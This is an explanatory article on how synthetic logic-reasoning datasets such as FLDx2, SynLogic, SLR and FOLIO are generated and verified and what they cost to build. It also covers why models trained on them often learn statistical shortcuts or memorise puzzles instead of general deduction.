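There are infinitely many valid deduction rules, so no dataset can include them all. FLD therefore relies on the completeness of first-order logic, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1930. Completeness means that a small set of basic rules, which the FLD paper calls axioms, is enough to derive every valid rule in several steps. Anything derived from the axioms is also valid. A model that mastered the axioms and could chain them without limit could therefore carry out any first-order deduction.

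The syllogism, for example, derives "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C" in one step when it is known as a rule. Deriving the same result from the axioms alone takes three steps. The first supposes that A is true and uses modus ponens to get B. The second uses modus ponens again to get C. The third concludes "if A then C", because C followed from supposing A.

Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it is short or that a model can find it. With *a* rules to choose from at each step, a proof *d* steps deep can follow very roughly *a* to the power *d* patterns. For eight steps, that is 256 patterns with RuleTaker's two rules and 100 million with about ten rules, as in FLD.

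T5's results fit this estimate. Morishita and colleagues trained it on proofs up to eight steps deep. When the proofs used only if-then rules, it got 93.5% right at one step and 37.7% at eight. When they used all the axioms, it got 95.9% right at one step, 23.7% at three and 1.2% at eight, so training on deep proofs was not enough for T5 to learn them. Today's models are far stronger and can probably handle longer proofs, but the number of patterns still grows just as fast with proof length.

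FLDx2 therefore includes well-known theorems, such as the syllogism, alongside the axioms, for a total of about 50 rules. Having more rules to choose from makes each step harder but shortens the proofs. Three syllogisms in a row take about nine steps from the axioms, so with ten rules there are a billion possible patterns. With 50 rules, they take three steps, so there are 125,000.

| | RuleTaker (2020) | FLD (2023) | FLDx2 (2024) |
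|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random facts | Random proof | Random proof |
| Vocabulary | About 100 words | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Deduction rules | 2, both for if-then statements | 13 axioms | About 50, axioms and theorems |

### A five-step problem may need only two steps

A drawback of starting from a proof is that the generator measures the problem's difficulty by the length of that one proof. The hypothesis may have shorter proofs, or so many different ones that no particular step is needed.

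To measure how much this matters, Juran and colleagues computed which steps occur in every possible proof of each problem. On average, 400 FLDx2 problems with a stated depth of five had about two such steps, and their smallest proofs had about three steps. Roughly three quarters of the text in FLDx2 problems was distractors. ProofWriter, a successor of RuleTaker, defines depth by the shallowest proof, and its problems of depth five required nearly five steps.

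The figures depend on which rules are allowed. If a problem gives a fact *a* and a chain of five if-then statements leading from *a* to *f*, modus ponens alone allows one proof of *f*, and each of its five steps is necessary. If a reasoner may also use the syllogism to merge neighbouring statements, there are 42 minimal proofs, and no step is common to all of them. Every premise is still needed, so the problem has not become trivial. Adding rules cannot make an avoidable step necessary, so the finding that FLDx2 forces few steps would also hold for a reasoner with more rules. However, the audit left out the 35% of depth-five problems that its rules could not derive, including those with proofs by supposition, and these may be harder.

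This is mainly a problem for anyone who uses FLDx2 as a test, because a model that solves "five-step" problems may never have carried out five steps in a row. It may matter less for training, since models in the same study learned about equally well from problems that required every planned step and problems that did not. The paper also describes a generator that produces only problems in which every planned step is necessary.

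### Puzzles for reinforcement learning

FLDx2 stores a solution for each problem, so it is suitable for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and a verifier.

*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) defines this arrangement as a pair of programs, a generator and a verifier. The generator produces a problem as text and a hidden formal description of it. The verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the hidden description fixes a single right answer, a solver can compute it, and the verifier only has to compare the submitted answer with the solver's.

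Other puzzles have several right answers, so the verifier must test the answer itself. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 2, 3, 4 and 6, both 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) and 2 × 6 + 3 × 4 are correct. A verifier can accept both by checking that each expression uses every number once and equals 24. Such a check is much easier to write than a program that finds every solution.

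*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the company MiniMax, covers 35 tasks, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, ciphers, scheduling, and puzzles about who is lying. The team wrote generators for 33 of them and took the data for the other two, zebra puzzles and ARC-AGI, from existing sources. Each task has its own verifier. Many of the tasks are searches, in which the solver tries something, reaches a contradiction and goes back, and few resemble the deductions in FLDx2.

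Each generator has settings that control difficulty, such as the size of a Sudoku grid. The generator produces a puzzle under those settings, automated checks confirm that it has a solution, and a template turns it into a written question. A developer who needs harder problems can change the settings and run the program again, which is impossible with a fixed set of exam questions.

The difficulty settings matter because the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. It makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that earned more than the others. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem. Liu, Fan and colleagues therefore limited the difficulty of each task to the hardest settings at which DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a problem at least once in ten tries. For the lower limit, they chose the easiest settings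 at which ordinary chat models succeeded no more than half the time. This produced about 33,000 problems for a model with 32 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model they made an easier set of about 16,000, leaving out eight tasks on which it never succeeded, even with easier settings. These limits reflect the models of early 2025. Training a current model would require harder settings, and for some puzzles a larger grid may add more bookkeeping than logical difficulty.

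### When the model must find the rule

In all the problems so far, the rules are given and the model works out what follows. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) instead generates inductive problems, in which the model must find the rule behind a set of examples.

Their examples are trains. One of the simplest problems has one eastbound train and one westbound train. Each has a single red car with a railing, but the eastbound train's car is long and the westbound train's is short. The model must write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that separates eastbound from westbound trains. The hidden rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a long car.

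The generator starts from that hidden rule. It generates a random train, applies the rule to find its direction, and keeps the train unless it already has enough examples of that direction. It repeats this until it has enough of both. The labels are therefore correct by construction, as in a problem built from a proof. The benchmark has about 19,000 problems across 20 levels, with longer rules and more trains at the higher levels. From the sixth level on, a language model writes 30% of the hidden rules to add variety, but a program still applies them, so the labels don't depend on the language model's reasoning.

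The verifier checks an answer by running the model's rule on the trains. In the paper's notation, a problem consists of background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. A rule H is correct if B and H together imply every example in E⁺ and none in E⁻. H does not have to be the hidden rule. "The train has no short car" separates the two trains above just as well as "the train has a long car", although the rules disagree about a train with one car of each kind. The certainty is weaker than in deduction, because the verifier establishes only that a rule fits the examples, and no finite set of examples can establish more.

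The verifier also computes a partial score, the fraction of trains that the rule classifies correctly. This gives a model some feedback even when its rule is partly wrong. The score can be misleading, though, because half the trains are eastbound, so a rule that calls every train eastbound scores 50%.

### What a verifier of final answers does not check

SynLogic's reward is 1 if the response has the required format and the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The verifier does not check the reasoning the model writes before the answer, so a correctly formatted response with an invalid step still gets the full reward if its final answer is correct.

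GPT-4 gave the right label for 52.4% of FLD problems but a correct proof for only 12.8%. Guessing explains part of the gap. If GPT-4 had solved 12.8% of the problems and guessed among three labels on the rest, it would have labeled about 42% correctly. Morishita and colleagues also read the proofs and found correct answers with incorrect reasoning, including steps whose conclusions did not follow from the facts cited. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because their scoring compared each proof with a single stored one, and problems in FLDx2, at least, often have several valid proofs.

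A correct answer is better evidence of sound reasoning in some puzzles than in others. Nobody completes a Sudoku grid by luck, but a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will be right in about eight of its 16 attempts, and training will then favour whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. How much of the answer the verifier checks also matters. Juran and colleagues examined zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid from clues about, say, who lives in which house. Every clue was necessary to complete the grid, but for 71% of the individual cells they tested, no particular step was essential. Checking the whole grid therefore tests reasoning much better than checking a single cell.

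A solver can check reasoning steps when they are formal, as in an FLD proof, by testing whether each conclusion follows from the facts it cites. In reinforcement learning the model usually reasons in free English, so a program would first have to translate each sentence into logic, and that translation had gone wrong in 42.5% of FOLIO's hand-checked entries. Rewarding only the final answer avoids the need for translation, but a model can then receive full marks for a solution that contains a logic-based hallucination.

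## What does a reasoning dataset cost to build?

Someone has to write a generator, templates and a verifier before a program can produce any problems, but each additional problem costs almost nothing. People can start writing problems straight away, but the thousandth takes about as long as the tenth. A language model needs little preparation and costs well under a dollar per problem, but its answers are less certain to be correct. The cheapest method therefore depends on how many problems a developer needs and how thoroughly someone must check them.

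### People: FOLIO and LogiQA

Schoelkopf and colleagues spent 980 hours on FOLIO's 1,430 conclusions, or about 41 minutes per conclusion. The hours cover two stages of writing, three of review and a final check with a logic solver. The team does not report how many annotators it had or what it paid them.

The work needed skilled people. The annotators were all fluent in English and had studied first-order logic, and they attended several training sessions. Only specialists in natural language processing or logic reviewed the wording and the formulas.

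Revision must have taken much of the time. A screen for factual errors and bias caught 39.2% of the stories, which the team then rewrote. For example, a claim about all science fiction became a claim about all the science fiction "that Dan knows". A later review added premises that the writers had taken for granted, such as the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Some labels were still wrong after these revisions. Schoelkopf and colleagues say they did not expand the dataset because of the effort annotation takes.

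Collecting existing questions is cheaper, because an examining body has already paid experts to write them. For LogiQA, Liu, Cui and colleagues rejected 38% of the questions they downloaded, and three proofreaders sent faulty translations back to the five translators. The paper reports neither hours nor pay, but its average lengths imply about 1.3 million words, or about 530 working days of translation at an assumed 2,500 words a day.

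The supply of exam questions is also limited. AR-LSAT draws on nearly 90 law-school admission tests, each with about 23 logic-game questions. At that rate, 100,000 questions would take more than 4,000 tests, and the exam no longer includes logic games.

Licensing can restrict the supply further. The civil-service questions were publicly available on an official website, but Liu, Cui and colleagues mention no licence terms when they describe how they collected them. Public access does not imply permission to train a commercial model on the questions, so a company would have to establish the terms first. A team that generates its own problems can set the terms itself, as Morishita and colleagues did when they released FLDx2 and its code under a permissive licence.

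### Programs: free to run, not free to write

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe program-generated problems as free, because an ordinary computer can produce any number of them without graphics processors or paid access to a model. They made 10,000 training problems with each of four generators. But "free" refers only to running the generators, which already existed. The team still had to write 11 worked examples by hand for each of two logic tasks to show the models how to answer.

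For FLDx2, Morishita and colleagues wrote English templates for each type of formula by hand. They do not report how long this took, and they started from the earlier FLD generator. A developer who wants a different kind of problem has to repeat much of the initial work, because templates for "if F then G" don't help generate a Sudoku. SynLogic needed 33 new generators for this reason.

A bug in a generator can affect thousands of problems, as the contradictory proofs in the first version of FLD showed, but one correction removes the fault from every problem the program writes afterwards. The wrong labels in the human-written FOLIO had unrelated causes, so someone had to find them one at a time. Generated data also takes less work to check, because a solver can test every formula automatically and a person can review a template once instead of reading every problem that uses it. However,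 templates that sound natural alone may read badly when combined.

### Language models: cheap problems, uncertain answers

The cheapest way to use a language model is to have it write solutions to existing problems. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected 68,983 such solutions from GPT-4 for *LogiCoT* and used them to train a much smaller model, a method called distillation. Only 5,606 of the problems were exam questions. The rest came from FOLIO, from a program-generated dataset and from a set of school science questions with hand-built explanations.

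Three annotators rated 200 of GPT-4's reasoning chains, or 0.3% of the total, on a scale from 1 to 5. The chains averaged 4.7 for coherence and 4.5 for faithfulness (not inventing details). Liu and colleagues had early access to GPT-4 and do not report what the calls cost.

These ratings may miss inherited errors. The team gave GPT-4 the official answer to guide its solution, so a wrong answer could lead it to write a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. LogiCoT also took some of its English-to-logic translations from FOLIO, whose formulas are often wrong.

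Morishita and colleagues add that the supply of existing problems limits the size of a distilled dataset, and that distillation cannot improve the strongest models, which have no better model to learn from. The second drawback is less serious in reinforcement learning with a verifier, which needs no better model.

In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models write the problems too. GPT-5 listed 1,179 topics in eight subjects and wrote doctoral-level problems with short answers. About half of the resulting problems were in mathematics. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then checked every problem, and the team kept only those that both accepted. The model calls for writing and checking cost about $2,000, or 22 cents for each of the 9,225 problems kept. This excludes the cost of running Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which wrote solutions averaging 11,000 words. Zhu and colleagues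 do not report how many problems failed the checks.

Two checkers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of GPT-5's answers are wrong, and that GPT-5 and o4-mini, as checkers, each accept 20% of the wrong answers and all of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, about 1% of the kept problems have wrong answers. If they accept exactly the same wrong answers, nearly 5% do. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern because GPT-5 was checking its own work and both models come from the same company. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may share biases, but they did no large-scale human check because using experts in so many fields would be slow and expensive.

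They asked two models to rank the problems against human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. On a scale from 1 point for last place to 3 for first, o4-mini gave GPT-5's problems an average of 2.67 and the human-written ones 1.14. But o4-mini had already screened GPT-5's problems for clarity, so its preference is unsurprising. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not screened them, gave similar rankings. Both models ranked the problems on clarity and depth, not on whether the answers were right.

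### SATBench: a solver, a model and people

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently, using a language model for the wording and a solver for the answers. A program generates a formula, and the solver determines whether all its conditions can be true together, so each puzzle tests logical consistency. GPT-4o then turns the formula into a story, for example about musicians choosing which genres to perform.

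The remaining risk is mistranslation. GPT-4o compared each condition with the original formula, and a model also translated the story back into logic so that the solver could check whether the answer had changed. The team discarded puzzles that failed either check, but did not report how many. People then examined 100 of the 2,100 remaining puzzles. All the story set-ups were correct, and 97% of the conditions were translated accurately. One condition should have meant that if Dr. Brown has project 0, he also has project 1, but GPT-4o wrote "if Dr. Brown is not assigned project 0".

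Such an error can go undetected because the solver compares only the final answers, and two different formulas may both have a solution. The puzzle's label is still correct if the model translated the story back accurately, but a step-by-step solution to the original formula may not fit the English. The remaining errors therefore matter less for training that rewards only the answer than for supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Wei and colleagues do not report the money or hours spent.

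| Route | Fixed cost | Each added problem | Checking | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write (FOLIO) | Guidelines and training | About 41 minutes, including review | Experts read every problem | Isolated mistakes |
| People collect (LogiQA) | Low | Selection and translation | Proofreaders | Ambiguity or mistranslation |
| A program generates (FLDx2) | Generator, templates and verifier | Almost nothing | A solver, plus a review of the templates | One bug in many problems |
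| A model writes (CHIMERA) | Prompts and software | 22 cents, plus running the solution model | Other models, included in the 22 cents | Plausible mistakes that checkers share |

### When does a generator pay for itself?

Suppose annotators earn $30 an hour and work at FOLIO's pace. Each problem then costs about $20.60. Suppose also that a generator takes 400 hours to build, at $100 an hour, and that running it costs nothing. The wages and the 400 hours are assumptions, and only the pace comes from a real project. The generator becomes cheaper at

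$40,000 ÷ $20.60 ≈ 1,950 problems.

A dataset of FOLIO's size would therefore be cheaper to write by hand, at about $29,000, than with a generator, at $40,000. Writing a dataset of FLDx2's size, with 100,000 problems, would take annotators about 68,500 hours and cost over $2 million. At that size, the generator would still be far cheaper even if it took ten times as long to build.

A generator for simple puzzles takes less work to build, but a varied dataset needs many generators. Assuming 40 hours per generator, SynLogic's 33 would cost $132,000 and break even at about 6,400 problems, well below the dataset's total of about 33,000.

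Model-written problems are harder to beat on price. If the prompts and software take 80 hours ($8,000) and each problem costs 22 cents, the $40,000 generator becomes cheaper only at about 145,000 problems. If a person also spends 15 minutes checking each problem, the break-even point falls to about 4,100. Checking costs far more than writing, and 15 minutes is optimistic for a doctoral-level problem.

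### Paying for the training

Morishita and colleagues trained their models for one pass over 100,000 FLDx2 problems, in 390 steps of 256 problems each. The problems contain about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They report computing time only for the whole project, which took about a week on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. That total covers preliminary experiments, two model sizes, several rival datasets and repeated runs.

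A single run takes much less compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 29 GPU-hours. Real runs lose time to communication between GPUs, but the order of magnitude should be right.

Reinforcement learning costs more than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate its own attempts, including those that fail. Zhu and colleagues used both methods on a model with only 4 billion parameters. On eight H200 GPUs, supervised fine-tuning took about 13 hours (104 GPU-hours) and reinforcement learning took about seven days (1,344 GPU-hours). During reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and o4-mini graded the answers, which required further paid calls. Checking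 answers with a program would avoid the grading fee but not the cost of generating the attempts. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the GPU time for reinforcement learning cost about $4,000, twice as much as the calls that produced the dataset.

Problems that are cheap to build can therefore be expensive to train on if they teach the model little. Before training, the same small model solved about 88% of the problems in three existing datasets, DAPO-Math-17K, DeepMath-103K and OpenScience, but only 37.5% of those in CHIMERA. Errors in CHIMERA's reference answers may account for some of that difference, since they cause correct solutions to be graded as wrong.

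### What cheap generation does not buy

Generating more problems does not necessarily add variety. Schoelkopf and colleagues counted 48 distinct logical sentence structures in RuleTaker's 500,000 problems and 76 in FOLIO's 1,430 conclusions and their premises. A programmer can add templates, but each one takes more human work.

Natural questions are also harder to read. Kabra and colleagues contrast a generated question, which asks for the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend, with one from HotpotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The HotpotQA question asks which other towns merged into the ward that gave a Japanese electronics chain its name. Both require the reader to connect several facts, but the second also takes some effort to understand. For questions like the second, training on real examples still worked better than training on generated ones, though real examples cost more and are in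 limited supply. SATBench's stories make the wording more varied, but they are still lists of conditions that a program chose at random.

A generator can cover only tasks whose rules someone can write down, and CHIMERA's prompts require a single answer that is easy to verify. Many everyday questions, such as whether a vague contract permits a late delivery, meet neither condition. Even FOLIO avoids some of this difficulty, because its reviewers added premises that the writers had left out. People would have to decide what a reasonable reader takes for granted to teach a model which unstated premises it may assume in ordinary questions, and a solver cannot check that decision.

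## Why can a model master one logic dataset and fail on another?

Synthetic problems are useful only if a model that trains on them learns the logic. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model until it solved generated logic problems almost perfectly. When they tested it on problems of the same kind generated by a different program, its accuracy on the longest ones fell to little better than chance.

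### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues called their problems SimpleLogic and kept them as plain as possible. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a question. In one example, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. The dozens of rules include "if lonely, then tame", "if tame, then friendly" and "if friendly, then dull". The answer is therefore True, and the shortest proof takes three steps.

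A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150, whose meanings don't affect the answer. It has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. There is no "not" or "or", and the wording never varies. As in RuleTaker, anything that can't be proved from the facts and rules is False. The depth of a True problem is the length of its shortest proof, from 0 (the answer is already a listed fact) to 6. For a False problem, it is roughly how far a search must go before every possible proof has failed.

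The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT passes the whole problem through 12 layers of computation and outputs True or False, without writing any reasoning. To show that BERT was large enough for the task, the team proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps.

They proved it by setting BERT's parameters by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions are known to hold. Each rule has three slots for conditions, and always-true fillers occupy any spare slots. A true condition has a value of at least 0.8 and a false one at most 0.2. Three true conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, but if any is false the sum is at most 2.2, so a threshold between those values works as "and". This hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth ten. It remained unclear whether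 training would find such parameters.

### Two ways to draw the same problems

If a program drew SimpleLogic problems uniformly, over 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that produce more varied problems. The rules-first sampler picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random and computes what follows. The labels-first sampler randomly assigns true or false to each adjective, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. For example, if B is true and D is false, it will never add the rule "if B, then D". Both samplers can produce every SimpleLogic problem, but a problem common under one may be very rare under the other.

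The team drew 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 per depth, and split them into training, validation and test sets. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
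| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Training on data from both samplers did not solve the problem. When the team slightly changed the labels-first sampler so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

BERT had not learned the rules of logic, since those rules are the same whichever program generates the problem. The fourth row is especially odd, because accuracy is lower at depth 2 than at depth 6. A model that reasoned but made occasional mistakes would do worse on longer proofs.

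### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic problem can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer True.

Suppose there are three adjectives, A, B and C. A is the only fact, and the question is whether C is true. There are six possible rules with one condition each, such as "if A, then B" and "if C, then A". C is provable if the problem includes "if A, then C", or both "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Counting every possible set of rules gives this:

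| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible problems | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Problems where C is True | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Share True | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If a generator picks each number of rules equally often, a model can be right 85% of the time without applying any of the rules, by answering True whenever there are three or more.

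The rules-first data has the same pattern. About half of the problems with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. This statistical shortcut comes from logic itself, whereas many others come from careless writing or a small vocabulary. It will therefore appear in almost any sample not designed to exclude it. But the exact relation between the number of rules and the answer differs between samplers, so a model that has learned it from one sampler will make mistakes on data from another.

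In datasets with an Unknown label, short problems tend to be Unknown for a similar reason. As long as the premises stay consistent, an extra premise can turn Unknown into True or False, but never the reverse. A model that learned this pattern would tend to assert conclusions from long texts whether or not the texts supported them. Arbitrary content and a large vocabulary, two of the design principles behind FLDx2, do not remove this clue, because it does not depend on the words.

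### Balancing one feature leaves others

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules as a clue, Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers. For each number of rules, they discarded problems until half of the remaining ones were True. This would cut the 2,322 problems with 80 rules to 339. To keep the dataset at its original size and mix, they had to generate ten times as many problems, 5.6 million, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Even then, they balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data.

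The BERT trained on ordinary rules-first data scored 95.5% at depth 6 on ordinary test problems but only 88.3% on balanced ones, so it had been relying on the number of rules. Training on balanced data raised accuracy on labels-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. Most of the failure remains unexplained, and other clues probably account for much of it.

The number of facts is another clue, as is the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Clues are stronger in combination. If a share *p* of a group of problems is True, balancing the group keeps only 2(1 − *p*) of it, so the generator must produce 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many problems. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, so the generator must produce about 5.5 times as many. If the rules also have a certain average length, the share is 97.5% and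 the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the factor is about 56.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is computationally infeasible. Computing time seems the weaker part of that argument, because generating problems takes little of it. The harder difficulty is that researchers can't balance a feature they haven't thought of.

A generator could instead produce matched pairs of problems. Suppose A is the only fact and C is the question. The rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" make C True, while "if A, then B" and "if C, then B" make it False. The two problems have the same number of facts, rules and conditions, so a model cannot tell them apart by counting. But C appears after "then" only in the True problem, and a model could learn to look for that.

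### Writing out the steps

BERT had to reach its answer in a single pass. Current models can write out intermediate steps, so they can work through a six-step proof as a series of short problems. They also start with far more knowledge of mathematics, code and language.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses arithmetic to explain why written steps can help a model go beyond its training data. Suppose a model has trained only on one-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition. It can still solve 7 × 26, a new kind of problem for it, by writing out a series of familiar steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

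The SimpleLogic results partly support this idea. The BERT trained on rules-first data scored 99.8% on labels-first problems of depth 1, so its short inferences carried over. But the BERT trained on labels-first data scored only 66.9% on rules-first problems of the same depth, so even a single step can depend on a shortcut.

The mix of training problems matters too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Models trained on a mixture that included simple problems solved harder ones than any they had trained on. Those trained only on the hardest problems failed, and longer training seemed unlikely to help because their progress had levelled off.

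### Memorising knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "At least one of us is a knave" and Ben says "Ann is a knave". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible because knaves always lie, so Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ann says "We are both knaves" instead, Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. A model that has memorised the first puzzle is likely to get the second one wrong.

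Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used small changes like this to measure memorisation. Their memorisation score was the share of puzzles that a model solved in their original form but not consistently after a small change. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on generated puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly 100% of the easier training puzzles. The memorisation score for training puzzles with eight people was about 50%.

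The score probably overstates memorisation, since a model that reasons unreliably will also fail on some of the changed puzzles. The scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is better evidence of memorisation than the score alone.

The models also learned something general. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it the answers but no reasoning. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%. Eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 combinations, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Training on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on other sizes.

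However, all the puzzles came from the same generator, and changing the number of people is a weaker test than changing the generator. BERT also solved new problems from the sampler used in its training, and its failure appeared only when the sampler changed. Testing GPT-4o-mini on puzzles from a second generator that favours different kinds of statements would show whether it had learned a general method.

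Models that reason at length did much better on these puzzles without any fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles and 67% of those with 18 people. The best of the other models the team tested solved only 11% of the eight-person puzzles.

### The same logic in more difficult words

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, rewrote questions in more convoluted language while trying to keep the logic the same. Their benchmark has 1,108 questions, including 272 based on FOLIO. These are the scores on the FOLIO-based questions, without worked examples in the prompt:

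| Model | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning off) | 82% | 69% |

GPT-5's drop of 42 points is the most extreme result. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5 fell from 82% to 61%, half as large a drop but still well beyond sampling error. Some of its mistakes were clearly errors in logic. In one question, the premises established, in roundabout wording, that selling over a million copies is enough to put a game in a Top 10. GPT-5 treated those sales as necessary but not sufficient, so it rejected a conclusion that followed from the premises.

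One reason to be careful with the size of these drops is that some of the rewrites do not mean the same as the originals. Borah and colleagues turn "Humans are mammals" into a sentence saying it is false that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new sentence adds the claim that something is not an animal. In the benchmark's family puzzles, "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B", but A could then be the husband of B's wife's sister. Two annotators had checked the rewrites, and two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on the questions, so most of them are probably usable, but the answer key may mark some correct answers as wrong.

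The other reason is that a drop in score can have more than one cause. As with GPT-4's lower score on newer LogiQA questions, the models may have memorised the originals, or the new versions may be harder, since stacked negations require extra work even from a sound reasoner. Borah and colleagues favour memorisation, partly because a test for memorised text, run on LLaMA 3.1 8B, gave higher scores on the rewritten questions. That is weak evidence, because a model is unlikely to have memorised sentences written after its training.

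### Collapse as problems get more complex

A model can also fail on a second dataset because the problems in it are more complex. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, scored complexity by counting logical operators and proof steps, giving more weight to harder operators such as "either, or, but not both". They tested 16 models on problems with the labels True, False and Uncertain, and sorted the problems into nine groups by complexity. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the simplest group to 33.3% on the most complex, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 95.0% to 43.5%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 95.3% to 46.9%.

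Even among problems with a similar number of premises (about 14 to 17), accuracy fell from 78% to 50% as complexity rose, so longer text does not fully explain the decline.

The paper compares the decline to water freezing, with accuracy holding steady and then collapsing at a critical point. In its own figures, the decline looks more gradual for most models. DeepSeek V3.1 never lost more than about 12 points between neighbouring groups, although Qwen3-14B lost 25 points between two groups. A gradual decline needs no special explanation, because errors accumulate over a longer proof. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step proof without error only about 60% of the time.

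*Logical Phase Transitions* also reports that asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step raised its accuracy but did not move the point where the decline began. This may not hold for models that reason at length, since the longest responses in the paper's analysis of response length were only 415 tokens.

### Results on newer models

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a very simple task. People stand in a line, and the prompt lists, in random order, statements about neighbours such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem has an equivalent version that replaces some statements with their converse, such as "Bob is behind Amy".

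Without extended reasoning, these models still depended heavily on wording. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9% on the same underlying problems. It answered yes to 78% of the left-right questions, although yes was correct for only half. With 1,024 people and the front-behind wording, it answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but got both versions of a problem right only 57% of the time.

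Reasoning at length removed almost all of these errors. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original versions. At high effort, it scored 99.9% on the original versions and 99.4% on the equivalent versions, across problems with 4 to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, those scores fell to 94.0% and 65.0%, but Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they presented those problems, so length may not be the only cause. The failures also don't necessarily show difficulty with long deduction, because a person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, and finding that statement is enough to answer the question.

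The same study includes a training experiment similar to SimpleLogic's, but it changes the relation words instead of the sampler. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the relations in its training data. On "in front of" and "behind", which were not in that data, it scored between 54% and 57%, about the same as its 55.6% before fine-tuning. A version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for agreement across wordings, scored 81.2% on those words.

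The two methods used different data and computing budgets, so the experiment does not prove that reinforcement learning is better in general. With 256 or more people, even the improved model's answers to the two versions agreed no more often than expected by chance.

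## Does fine-tuning on generated logic improve other tasks?

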